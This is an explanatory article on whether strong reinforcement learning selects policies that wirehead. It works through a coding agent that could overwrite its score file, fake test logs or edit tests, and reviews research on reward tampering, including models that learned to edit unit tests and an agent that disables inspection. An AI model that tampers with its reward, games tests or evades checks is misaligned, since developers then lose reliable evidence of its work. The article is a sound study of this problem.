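# Whether powerful reinforcement learning selects policies that wirehead

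## What the question asks, and the terms it turns on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores instead of worked examples. The program acts, a scoring process returns a number called the reward, and a training procedure adjusts the program so that high rewards become more frequent. Developers of large language models now use this method to train models to write code, with automatic tests or a second model as the scorer.

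The reward stands in for a task that someone wants done, and a program may find a way to get the reward without doing the task. The extreme case is usually called wireheading, a name that goes back to experiments James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954, in which rats could press a button to stimulate the brain's pleasure centre through an electrode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the rats soon became addicted to the button and forgot to eat and sleep. Some alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) expect powerful enough reinforcement learning to produce systems that do something similar. Others think those researchers misunderstand what reward does during training.

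### The algorithm and the policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each available action. An episode is one attempt at a task from start to finish. A grader is whatever scores the agent's output in training, and it supplies the reward. The reinforcement-learning algorithm uses those rewards to change or choose the policy. Developers often switch the algorithm off when training ends and deploy the policy alone.

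People use "agent" loosely for both the learning algorithm and the policy it produces. "The agent maximizes reward" fairly describes the algorithm, which engineers built to search for policies with high reward. But people who say it of the policy are guessing at what a network has learned.

In a common family of methods, each round of training begins with the current policy playing out a batch of episodes, which the grader scores. The algorithm compares each reward with what the policy usually gets in similar situations. It then changes the network's weights slightly, making actions from better-than-usual episodes more probable and actions from worse-than-usual episodes less probable. This change is called the update. Credit assignment is the part of the algorithm that determines which actions or computations the update strengthens.

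This kind of learning is on-policy, meaning the algorithm learns only from actions the current policy took. Counterfactual feedback is information about the reward an untaken action would have brought, and it must come from another source, such as a model that predicts rewards. Without such a source, the algorithm can learn about an action only after the policy takes it. Exploration means trying actions other than those the policy currently favours.

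### A coding agent with three options

Suppose a coding agent gets a programming task and a computer in each episode. The grader runs some tests and stores a score between 0 and 1 in a file, and the algorithm reads the reward from that file. If the agent does the task honestly, its reward averages 0.8 because some honest attempts contain bugs. It can also fail and get 0, or overwrite the stored score with a 1.

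If the policy works honestly with probability *h*, fails with probability *f* and overwrites with probability *w*, its average reward is

*J* = 0.8*h* + 0*f* + 1*w*, with *h* + *f* + *w* = 1.

A half-trained policy with *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.4 earns 0.48. A policy that always works honestly earns 0.8, and one that always overwrites earns 1, the most any mixture can earn.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a version of this for tasks that run over many steps. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that a manipulating action yields 1 in every state, and that no honest action yields more than some *r* below 1 on average. Manipulating is then worth at least 1 − *r* more than any honest action (0.2 if *r* = 0.8), however heavily future rewards are discounted. The proof concerns the optimal policy for these rewards and does not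 model training, so it holds even when a policy with *w* = 0 never generates an episode that shows the reward for overwriting.

### Wireheading, specification gaming and reward-seeking

Wireheading means getting reward by interfering with the process that computes, stores or delivers it. Many papers call it reward tampering. Specification gaming means getting reward through an unintended solution while leaving that process untouched. Consider an agent that is rewarded for writing a program that passes a set of tests. If it overwrites its score, it is wireheading. If it reads the tests, sees that they check ten inputs, and writes a program that returns ten memorized answers, it is gaming the specification.

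Everitt and colleagues make the same distinction and exclude the "gaming" of a reward function from reward tampering. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) makes it within one set of experiments, in small grid worlds where an agent earns extra reward for relieving simulated needs. Repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up again, because each pick-up relieves a need, counts as "farming" the reward, while using a special action to reset the needs directly counts as wireheading.

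The better-known phrase "reward hacking" covers both. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it as optimizing an imperfect proxy reward in a way that leads to poor performance on the true reward. Switching from honest work to overwriting fits this definition because the proxy rises from 0.8 to 1 and the user ends up with no working code. Switching to memorized answers fits too. A report that a model "reward hacks" therefore doesn't show whether the model interfered with the reward process.

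Cases are hard to classify when it is unclear where the reward process begins. For example, test files are often in the same folder where the agent works. Everitt and colleagues propose that an agent tampers when it causes the failure of a condition that users rely on to keep the implemented reward in line with the intended one. One such condition is that nobody alters the grader's source code. By that standard, editing a test that the grader will run is tampering.

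Reward-seeking means choosing actions because of what one believes the grader or reward process will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) counts a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader, the reward signal or the oversight process, and lets its beliefs about them guide its behaviour. The policy may seek approval as an end in itself (terminal reward-seeking) or as a means to something else, such as escaping modification (instrumental reward-seeking).

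A reward-seeking coding agent might work honestly in every episode because it believes the grader rewards working code. In training, nobody could tell it from an agent that wants to help the user. The two would behave differently only where what the grader rewards differs from what the user wants. An agent might also overwrite its score out of a trained habit, without any beliefs about graders.

Højmark and colleagues report that two language models that had both learned to tamper with their tests differed widely in measured reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained the models on coding tasks graded by unit tests, with no check on how the models passed them. Both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of each model on documents that gave opposite accounts of which coding style the grader prefers and which the user prefers,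 and measured how far the model's style moved toward the one attributed to the grader. On short Python tasks, the shift was 83 percentage points for the test-editing version of gpt-oss-120b and 29 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, it was 7 points for the test-editing version and 0 for the original. The comparison between the two model families is rough because the documents revolved around OpenAI, which did not make Kimi.

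Evidence that models memorize test answers does not show that they would take control of the score file. Even if doing so provably yields the highest reward, it does not follow that any policy has the score as its goal.

### Why wireheading is possible at all

In the textbook model of reinforcement learning, the agent sends actions to its environment and receives observations and rewards, all through fixed channels. Actions can change the environment's state but not the reward function. For example, no legal move by a chess program edits the code that detects checkmate.

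An embedded agent's hardware, sensors and reward process are part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an imaginary agent called Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as the rest of her environment. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) traces the opportunity for wireheading to embedded agents' lack of clear input and output channels and their ability to modify their own internal parts.

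The coding agent is only modestly embedded, because its score is a file on a computer it can write to. If the developers move that file to a machine the agent cannot reach, *w* is stuck at 0 and honest work becomes the best available policy. But an agent can sometimes reach more than its designers planned. Everitt and colleagues cite a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves. A capable enough player could use it to set the score.

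An agent that can tamper will not necessarily do so. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event when it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. Overwriting the file meets both conditions. But they use "RL agent" for any agent that optimizes a cumulative reward signal, so their conclusions apply to a trained network only if it optimizes reward, which is the point in dispute here. They acknowledge this and set aside the case of a learned model with its own objective.

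### Where in the reward process the agent intervenes

In the short post *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, Leo Gao sorts these behaviours into finer categories by the point at which the agent acts. The coding agent could do any of them.

| Gao's term | What the coding agent would do | Possible without embedding? |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Write a program that returns memorized answers | Yes |
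| Reward-function input tampering | Fake the log that the tests read, so that a broken program looks like a working one | In many settings, wherever the reward function sees only part of the world |
| Reward-function tampering | Rewrite the tests so that every program passes | No |
| Wireheading, in the narrow sense | Overwrite the stored score | No |

Gao uses "wireheading" only for direct interference with the reward signal on its way into the algorithm. Metoyer's agent resets its needs, which are an input to its reward function, so it is not wireheading under Gao's definition. Everitt and colleagues use "reward-function tampering" for interference with either the grader's code or its output. The broad definition of wireheading covers everything in the table except specification gaming. The finer distinctions matter mostly for defence, because locking the score file does not stop an agent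 from faking a log.

Gao also warns that an agent that tampers with its reward function does not thereby change its goal, because the reward function need not be the policy's goal.

### "Selected for" and "aims at"

That warning depends on a distinction that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) draw in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* between what a system is optimized to do and what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap is designed to keep water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that internally searches through options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimizer in this sense depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone.

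A trained network may or may not be an optimizer. If it is, we need to distinguish two objectives. The base objective is the criterion training uses to select among policies, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected total reward. The mesa-objective is whatever the trained network itself pursues. "Risks from Learned Optimization" uses evolution as an analogy, though it warns against relying on it too heavily. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, yet it produced humans who place little value on how common their genes are and sometimes decide not to have children.

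In their toy case, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it gets a reward for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward throughout training. Their rewards would differ only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Wireheading policies can differ in the same way. One coding agent might follow a fixed routine of writing a 1 to a particular file path at the end of every episode. Another might search the computer for wherever the score is kept. A third might aim only to remain unmodified, and raise the score because high-scoring policies survive training. Each earns *J* = 1, and in that sense training selects for all three equally. If the developers then move the file, the fixed routine fails, while the agent that aims at the score searches for the new location. The third agent's behavior depends on whether its score still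 affects its survival.

### The dispute and its two readings

The argument over wireheading took its present form on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. In a July 2022 essay, Alex Turner argued that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, and that trained policies generally will not come to value reward above all else. Gao agreed in a response that policies need not care about reward, but argued that a sufficiently powerful algorithm would still tend to choose policies that wirehead. A commenter objected that credit assignment can only strengthen what a policy actually does. Gao answered that the commenter was assuming a weak algorithm.

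"Does powerful reinforcement learning select for wireheading?" can therefore mean two things. The first is whether training with such an algorithm tends to end in policies that interfere with their reward. People who make selection-level arguments answer this by looking at which policy scores highest, without following the steps of training. The second is how training would reach such a policy, which is what critics of these arguments want to know. They ask about path dependence, the degree to which the final policy depends on the starting point and the order of events, and about inductive bias, a learning process's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training signal equally well.

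Training can produce a policy other than the highest-scoring one. In Metoyer's grid worlds, the best policy resets the agent's needs once or twice and then finishes the task. PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, solved one of these tasks in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action but in only 2 of 80 with it, where its policies stayed close to random. These runs used a small network and a fixed training budget, so they are weak evidence of what a much stronger algorithm would find.

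The question can also be about motive, that is, whether the resulting policies care about reward. It is harder to say what a yes would mean here, because for an embedded agent "reward" might mean the number in the file, the file itself, the grader's verdict or the update that follows, and a policy could pursue any of these without the others. Gao regards direct tampering with the signal as about the closest an embedded policy can come to maximizing reward. A policy might tamper for the sake of the number or, like the coding agent with its fixed routine, for no purpose.

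## The case that a powerful enough algorithm selects wireheading

Gao's argument runs from the agent's place in the world to a prediction about training. Written out in steps, it goes as follows:

1. The agent's sensors, its reward function, the stored reward and the learning algorithm are all parts of the world in which the agent acts.
2. Some possible policies therefore get high reward by setting the stored reward directly, altering the reward function or feeding it false inputs.
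3. Of all possible policies, these have the highest reward. In other words, they are the global optima.
4. A sufficiently powerful reinforcement-learning algorithm finds policies at or near the global optimum.
5. Such an algorithm will therefore tend to choose policies that wirehead.

Most of the disagreement is about step 4, which Gao leaves unstated. The claim that the reward process is part of the world is older and less controversial. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) pointed out that even an abstract reward like a board-game score "must be computed somewhere".

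The conclusion is about what policies do, and Gao grants Turner's point that they need not care about "reward". In Gao's account, a wireheading policy cares about some physical fact, such as a large number in one register (a small data store in a processor) or the misfiring of a particular transistor. A policy could even care about a register unconnected to the learning algorithm, but it would get no reward for this, so the algorithm would not select it.

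Gao also stresses that "powerful" describes the algorithm, not the policy. A clever policy trained by a crude algorithm may never wirehead, and he thinks humans are an example.

His overall position is more cautious than step 5. He writes that whether an agent wireheads depends on how powerful the algorithm is, its inductive biases, and how easily a policy can wirehead. Training might instead favour policies that care about what the designers wanted. In the comments he added that a powerful algorithm need not work by slightly perturbing its current policy, and that if the simplest policy cares about memory registers, training will probably end at that policy.

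An experiment by Africa and Ting shows how much the ease of wireheading can matter. They trained two small language models for 500 rounds with REINFORCE, a basic on-policy algorithm. In one condition, the model answered a question, graded its own answer, and received that grade as its reward. On a summarization task, Llama-3.1-8B's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries stayed near 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when an external measure supplied the reward. The algorithm was weak, but the model did not have to stumble on an unusual action because every episode already contained a grade. Llama-3.1-8B overrated its summaries by about 0.55 even when its grades had no effect on reward, compared with 0.92 when they determined it, so training amplified an existing tendency.

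### When wireheading is the best policy

The claim that wireheading policies are the global optima depends on how well honest work pays. Let *r* be the average reward for honest work in the coding example. A policy that never fails outright then earns

*J* = *rh* + *w* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*w*.

If *r* = 0.8, the only optimal policy is to always overwrite. If *r* = 1, every mixture of honest work and overwriting gives *J* = 1, so wireheading is still optimal but no better than honest work. Which policy the algorithm selects then depends on inductive bias and the order of events in training.

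Even when wireheading is the only optimum, an algorithm that gets merely close to it may return something else. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a policy whose reward is within *ε* of the maximum. Then *r* + (1 − *r*)*w* must be at least 1 − *ε*, which gives

*w* ≥ 1 − *ε*/(1 − *r*).

If honest work earns *r* = 0.8 and the algorithm guarantees a policy within *ε* = 0.05 of the maximum, that policy must overwrite its score at least 75% of the time. At *ε* = 0.2, it need never do so. If honest work improves to *r* = 0.99, a fully honest policy meets even a guarantee of *ε* = 0.01. So the more honest work earns, the closer to the maximum the algorithm must get before Gao's conclusion follows.

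Honest work can tie with wireheading only if rewards have a ceiling that honest work can approach. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of theoretical agents, includes a grid world with one tile that lets the agent replace every reward with the largest feasible number, about 10¹⁶. If the coding agent's score file accepted such numbers, overwriting it would earn more reward than even perfect honest work. Developers could restore the tie by having the algorithm cap scores at 1.

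Overwriting may also risk detection. Suppose the developers inspect a fraction *q* of episodes and enter a 0 wherever they find an altered score. Overwriting then earns 1 − *q* on average and beats honest work at *r* = 0.8 only if *q* is below 0.2. But the set of all policies may include one that also disables the inspection and earns the full 1. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) suggests that successful and stable wireheading could plausibly require control over all existing infrastructure. Such a policy might well earn the highest reward, but it would be extremely hard to carry out, and on Gao's own account that makes it a less likely result of training.

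Finally, the algorithm has to evaluate policies by the reward they actually receive. A commenter on Gao's post noted that some algorithms instead use a model to predict the future and apply a reward function defined on that model. If that function checks for working code, it gives a low rating to a predicted future with broken code and a 1 in the score file. But if it checks only test logs, it still gives a high rating to a future with a faked log.

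### An ideal agent with a delusion box

Researchers had studied wireheading in mathematically idealized agents long before Gao's post. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examined a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, gives more weight to those that shorter programs can produce, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

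Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's inputs. As part of each action, the agent can give the box a program that rewrites its observations, including the reward. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The agent does not initially know that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume it has explored enough to believe the box exists with as high a probability as their argument requires.

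Let *P* be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and *r* the average reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to output 1 is worth at least *P*, because the agent gets 1 if the box exists and cannot get less than 0 if it does not. Leaving the box alone is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), on the generous assumption that the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. Comparing the two, the agent uses the box at the latest when

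*P* > 1/(2 − *r*).

For *r* = 0.8, the threshold is about 83%. For *r* = 1, *P* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, so the argument gives no reason to use the box. This matches the tie in the coding example.

The result depends on the agent's goal. Ring and Orseau conclude that an agent with a goal defined on its observations would use the box too, and so would an agent that tries to predict its observations correctly. An agent that seeks knowledge would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing about the environment from observations it has programmed itself. They also consider a special case where the environment could replace the reward-maximizing agent's code with that of a simpleton that sets its own reward to 0. They argue that the optimal agent would then behave exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

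Ring and Orseau define their agent as one that plans to maximize reward, so their delusion-box result applies to a trained network only if training has made the network plan this way.

One reason to expect this comes from Everitt and Hutter (2018), who say in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the Bayesian ideal, in which an agent updates its beliefs by the laws of probability and acts on them. They caution against reading too much into such results, because neural networks update imperfectly. Better reasoning also would not by itself make a policy pursue reward. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) illustrate this with Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world.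 They write that a reinforcement-learning agent would enter the machine, while an agent with a utility function over the state of the world would not, and both could be perfect reasoners.

### Why observation cannot separate a reward from its meaning

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that treats reward as information about its goal. People send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world satisfies them, and the agent must work out what. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied them, and the paper states that "no observation can refute that".

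Suppose the coding agent has two hypotheses about its score. The intended hypothesis is that a high score comes from producing working code, and the signal hypothesis is that it comes from a high number in the score file. The two predict the same reward unless the agent overwrites the file. If it does so and receives a 1, the signal hypothesis predicted the reward correctly and the intended hypothesis did not. If someone notices and changes the number back to 0, the agent receives a 0, which is still what the signal hypothesis predicts, because the file now contains a 0.

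*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* describes an agent with a similar hypothesis, that its reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard in Oxford. A pure Bayesian agent that was unsure about this would benefit from experimenting with wireheading to test it, because it could then adapt its strategy to the result.

A calculation for the coding agent shows how little confidence this takes. Suppose it has *N* episodes left, gives probability *p* to the signal hypothesis, and expects a failed attempt to cost it one episode's reward and nothing more. If it tries overwriting once and then keeps to whichever method pays better, it expects

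*pN* + (1 − *p*) × 0.8(*N* − 1).

Working honestly in all *N* remaining episodes would earn 0.8*N*. Trying to wirehead is better when its chance of success, *p*, is greater than 4/(*N* + 4), which is 80% if one episode remains and about 0.4% if a thousand do.

Cohen restates the six assumptions behind the 2022 paper in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In the terms used here, they are:

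1. A sufficiently advanced agent generates hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. An advanced agent planning under uncertainty probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably does not have a large inductive bias against the signal hypothesis and in favour of the intended one.
4. Experiments that could tell the two hypotheses apart are possible, and cheap according to both.
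5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

Under the first four assumptions, the agent treats the signal hypothesis as plausible and tests it. The fifth adds that the agent can probably find some way to control its reward. The conclusion about wireheading depends only on these five. Cohen needs the assumption about winning games, which concerns a contest with humans over resources and infrastructure, for his further claim that such an agent would kill everyone.

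Cohen describes cases in which the assumptions would fail. An agent that plans for the worst case, or one that stays close to human behaviour, may decline to experiment even when experimenting has a high expected value. An agent that has only ever seen chess boards may strongly favour the intended hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler to specify than a world containing a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell. An agent that cares only about the near future gives up significant reward by experimenting, and one that has stopped learning gains nothing from it. Cohen expects most advanced agents to fall outside these exceptions because developers will want agents that plan far ahead, model the real world and keep learning.

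The assumption about hypotheses is the most contestable one for trained policies. Critics reply that a trained network may not form hypotheses about where reward comes from, because it may not be trying to get reward. Cohen answers with the example of an agent that is repeatedly put into unfamiliar video games and plays each one 50 times. To do well, it must notice what earns reward, work out why, and do more of it. He argues that an agent that has learned this strategy would consider it in other settings too, and would find that it works there.

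The example gives good reason to think that some tasks require a policy to pursue reward deliberately, because the policy sees its rewards as it acts and cannot succeed without learning from them. A coding agent that never sees its scores does not need to do this, and can earn 0.8 by aiming at working code. The example cannot show whether a policy trained on both kinds of task would generalize the strategy from games to coding.

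### Two meanings of "sufficiently powerful"

"Sufficiently powerful" can refer to an ideal optimizer, which by definition returns the highest-reward policy of all possible policies. In the coding example with *r* = 0.8, that policy always overwrites. *AIXIjs* similarly calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational thing for a reward maximizer to do. On this reading, Gao's step 4 is true but implies nothing about training, and the argument depends entirely on whether wireheading is possible and whether it yields the most reward.

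"A powerful enough algorithm" can also mean one that someone could run, with limited computation and experience. The claim is then a prediction that better algorithms will get close enough to the optimum to find wireheading wherever it yields the most reward. That prediction could be false even if the claims about the ideal optimizer are true.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show what would guarantee this prediction. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its policy converges with probability 1 to the best value attainable from its current position. Weak asymptotic optimality requires this convergence only on average over time. Both standards are lenient about traps, because an agent that has fallen into one still counts as optimal if it does as well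 as possible from there.

Suppose the coding agent never loses the ability to overwrite, and overwriting always earns 1 while honest work earns at most 0.8. The best attainable value is then 1. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must approach that value, so in the long run it must overwrite nearly all the time. This holds even if the agent starts out with no tendency to overwrite, because the definition applies to every computable environment, regardless of the agent's starting point.

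Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that strong asymptotic optimality requires exhaustive exploration. If a recognizable situation keeps recurring, the agent must carry out every finite, computable course of action from that situation infinitely often.

To see why, suppose the agent tries something nine times and never again. There is a computable environment that behaves like the real one until the tenth try and then gives maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two apart from what it has observed, so if it never makes the tenth try, it falls short of the optimum in that environment. The same reasoning applies after the tenth try, the eleventh and so on.

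Their proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Lasting wireheading would seem to break this assumption, but they note that the known asymptotically optimal agents explore this way whether or not it holds.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter's main theorem is that if an agent tries everything, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so restricted that it could not destroy itself if it tried. They count the second outcome as incapacitation.

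Simpler methods of exploration lack this guarantee. In one common method, the agent takes a random action with a small probability that shrinks over time. If that probability is 1/*t* at step *t*, the agent may never learn about opportunities that become rarer at an exponential rate.

Even an agent that reasons perfectly can miss the best action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter give an example with two actions. Action 0 always earns 0.5. Action 1 earns 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this time never comes. Future rewards count for 10% less with each step. Trying action 1 at the very start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes about 99% confident that the action will never earn anything. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from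 action 0, so the agent never tries action 1 again, even if it would earn 1 from step 200 on.

Action 1 could just as well be overwriting the score. An agent that maximizes the reward it expects might therefore never wirehead, even in a world where wireheading yields the most reward. Ring and Orseau avoid this outcome only by assuming that the agent has already explored enough to believe that the delusion box exists.

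Real training is more favorable to Gao's argument than this setting is. Cohen, Catt and Hutter's environments never restart, whereas developers can run each coding episode on a disposable computer, where a destructive action ruins only that episode. Exploration there is much safer than their theorem suggests. But it is still finite, and a practical algorithm can try only a small part of what a capable agent could do. The claim that such an algorithm would find wireheading therefore needs evidence from the particular case, for instance that overwriting is simple or that the algorithm can learn about it in advance.

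### Computability and the end of training

One commenter on Gao's post questioned whether an optimizer could find the optimal policy even in principle. Because the optimizer is part of the world, it would have to model itself to work out the best policy, and this might lead to a regress with no computable answer. Relatedly, Ring and Orseau concede that only incomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy.

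This objection counts against any algorithm that is supposed to find the optimum in every environment, but Gao's conclusion does not require one. The coding agent can write a 1 to a file with a single line of code. If rewards cannot exceed 1, no policy can do better than one that averages 1, and showing this does not require a self-model. The objection is stronger when the agent must outmaneuver people who adapt to its actions in order to keep its reward high. Even then, a computable policy that wireheads imperfectly and earns 0.95 does better than one that works honestly and earns 0.8.

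Another commenter pointed out that selection happens only during training. Suppose two policies both overwrite their scores, and one then disconnects the learning algorithm. Up to that moment they have earned the same reward, so the algorithm cannot select one over the other. Nor can it select between a policy that always works honestly and one that works honestly during training but overwrites scores after deployment.

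The point is correct, and it limits Gao's argument to behaviour while the algorithm is running and the reward still affects the policy. How a policy behaves afterwards depends on how it generalizes, which the reward alone does not determine. A policy that disconnects the algorithm partway through training also prevents further selection. If it overwrites its score in only 30% of episodes at that point, no later update will raise the figure to 100%, however powerful the algorithm was.

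## The case that updates can only reinforce what the current policy does

The commenter who objected to Gao's *Towards deconfusing wireheading and reward maximization* (2022) accepted that reinforcement learning strengthens wireheading once it occurs. If the coding agent overwrites its score and receives a 1, the next update makes overwriting more likely. But the commenter said the algorithm reinforces policies that short-circuit their reward only "if they are instantiated", meaning that the agent carries them out during training. Credit assignment has feedback only on what the agent did.

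The commenter therefore considered selection-level arguments weak, because they leave out how each update depends on the current policy. The commenter expected this dependence to hold however strong the algorithm is, especially when the policy is clever in the way a human is. The commenter doubted that an algorithm could be built without this dependence, but did not rule it out.

Gao's own account of humans includes the same mechanism. He treats the brain's reward circuitry as the learning algorithm and the rest of the brain as the policy. The circuitry is too crude to recognize brain electrodes as an option until someone inserts them, and then it rewires the rest of the brain to want to keep them. The rest of the brain knows about electrodes beforehand and can avoid them. Gao thinks this is possible because the circuitry is weak, though it still sometimes overrides the rest of the brain,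 as in addiction. He suggested that circuitry with a little planning ability could steer people toward things they did not yet know were addictive. The commenter agreed that such algorithms are possible, but asked which part of the objection relied on the algorithm being weak.

For policy-gradient methods, the family that includes REINFORCE and PPO, the answer is in the mathematics of the update.

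### Deriving the policy gradient

Let *τ* stand for an episode, that is, a sequence of situations *s* and actions *a*. Let *R*(*τ*) be its total reward and *P*(*τ*) the probability that the current policy produces it. The policy's average reward is

*J* = Σ *P*(*τ*) *R*(*τ*),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes. The gradient, written ∇, is the list of derivatives with respect to the network's weights, and it gives the direction in which to move the weights to raise *J* fastest. The weights affect how probable an episode is, but the reward for a given episode is a fixed number, so

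∇*J* = Σ ∇*P*(*τ*) *R*(*τ*).

The algorithm cannot compute this sum directly, because it has only the episodes that the policy has played. But the derivative of log *P* is ∇*P*/*P*, so ∇*P* = *P* ∇log *P*, and therefore

∇*J* = Σ *P*(*τ*) *R*(*τ*) ∇log *P*(*τ*).

This is an average over episodes drawn from the policy itself, which the algorithm can estimate by playing a batch of them.

The probability of an episode is a product of the probability of the starting situation, the probabilities π(*a*|*s*) that the policy gives to each action taken, and the probabilities with which the environment moves to each new situation. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the weights. The rest drop out, leaving

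∇*J* = average of [*R*(*τ*) × Σ ∇log π(*a*|*s*)],

where the inner sum runs over the actions taken in the episode.

Most implementations subtract a baseline from the reward, usually an estimate of the policy's average reward. This doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is 0. The difference between an action's reward and the policy's average reward is called the action's advantage.

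The environment's terms have dropped out, so computing the estimate doesn't require knowing how actions lead to rewards, or even that the reward is stored in a file. Every remaining term belongs to an action the policy took. If no episode in a batch includes overwriting, the reward for overwriting doesn't appear in the estimate, and the update would be the same whether that reward was 0 or a million.

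### The softmax form

A network usually produces a score *z* for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, in which π(*b*) equals exp *z*(*b*) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A small increase in *z*(*b*) changes log π(*b*) at the rate 1 − π(*b*), and changes the log-probability of every other action at the rate −π(*b*). Substituting this into the policy gradient for a single decision gives

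∂*J*/∂*z*(*b*) = π(*b*) × [*r*(*b*) − *J*],

where *r*(*b*) is the average reward for action *b*. In other words, each action's score changes in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

The half-trained coding agent works honestly about 60% of the time and fails about 40%, so it earns 0.48 on average. Suppose it also overwrites its score once in a million episodes.

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Change in score (× step size) |
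|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.6 | +0.32 | +0.192 |
| Failure | 0.4 | −0.48 | −0.192 |
| Overwriting | 0.000001 | +0.52 | +0.00000052 |

Overwriting has the largest advantage, but its score rises about 370,000 times more slowly than that of honest work. Its probability falls at first, because the rising score of honest work gives honest work a larger share of the total probability. With a step size of 0.1, one update cuts the probability of overwriting by about 0.4%.

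The formula also shows how training can stop short of the optimum. The scores stop changing when every action has either zero probability or zero advantage. A policy that always works honestly meets this condition, because honest work earns exactly the average and overwriting has zero probability. Training therefore leaves it at a reward of 0.8, although 1 is available. A softmax with finite scores never gives an action a probability of exactly zero, so the exact gradient would still push a real network somewhat toward overwriting. But a gradient estimated from a batch of episodes includes the reward for overwriting only if overwriting occurs in at least one of them.

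### A program with two branches

The commenter compared credit assignment to computing gradients through a program with branches, to explain why it doesn't account for actions the policy didn't take. Suppose a program multiplies its input *x* by a parameter *a* if *x* is positive, and by a parameter *b* otherwise. For *x* = 2, it runs the first branch and outputs 2*a*. The derivative of the output is 2 with respect to *a* and 0 with respect to *b*, because the program never ran the second branch. The derivative with respect to *b* would be 0 even if a different value of *b* would make that branch produce a much better result.

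Unlike this program, a policy chooses its branch at random, and training adjusts the probabilities. Suppose the coding agent works honestly with probability *p* and otherwise overwrites its score. Its average reward is 0.8*p* + (1 − *p*), whose derivative with respect to *p* is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The exact derivative depends on the rewards of both branches, and because it is negative, the agent raises its average reward by overwriting more often.

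The algorithm has to estimate this derivative from individual runs. Without a baseline, an honest run contributes 0.8/*p* and an overwriting run contributes −1/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.999, that is about +0.8 for each honest run and −1,000 for each overwriting run. Over a typical thousand runs, with 999 honest and one overwriting, the average is −0.2, which is the correct value. If no overwriting run occurs, the average is +0.8, which has the wrong sign. A baseline of 0.8 would cancel the honest runs' contribution and make that estimate zero, but this still would not show that overwriting gets more reward.

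So the analogy holds for policy gradients, except that the exact gradient includes the evidence about a branch that most batches lack. A larger batch is more likely to include a run that takes the branch. A stronger algorithm helps to that extent, though each update still depends on what the policy did.

### Turner's essay

The commenter was drawing on Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which Gao was responding to. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. Such an agent need not represent reward internally or search for ways to get it, so the definition is broader than reward-seeking, which requires beliefs about the grader or the reward process.

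Turner argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with neural networks) will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and above all else. He also argues that reward is a signal that changes the network, not a statement of how good an outcome is. He proposes calling it a "cognition-updater" to avoid suggesting pleasure.

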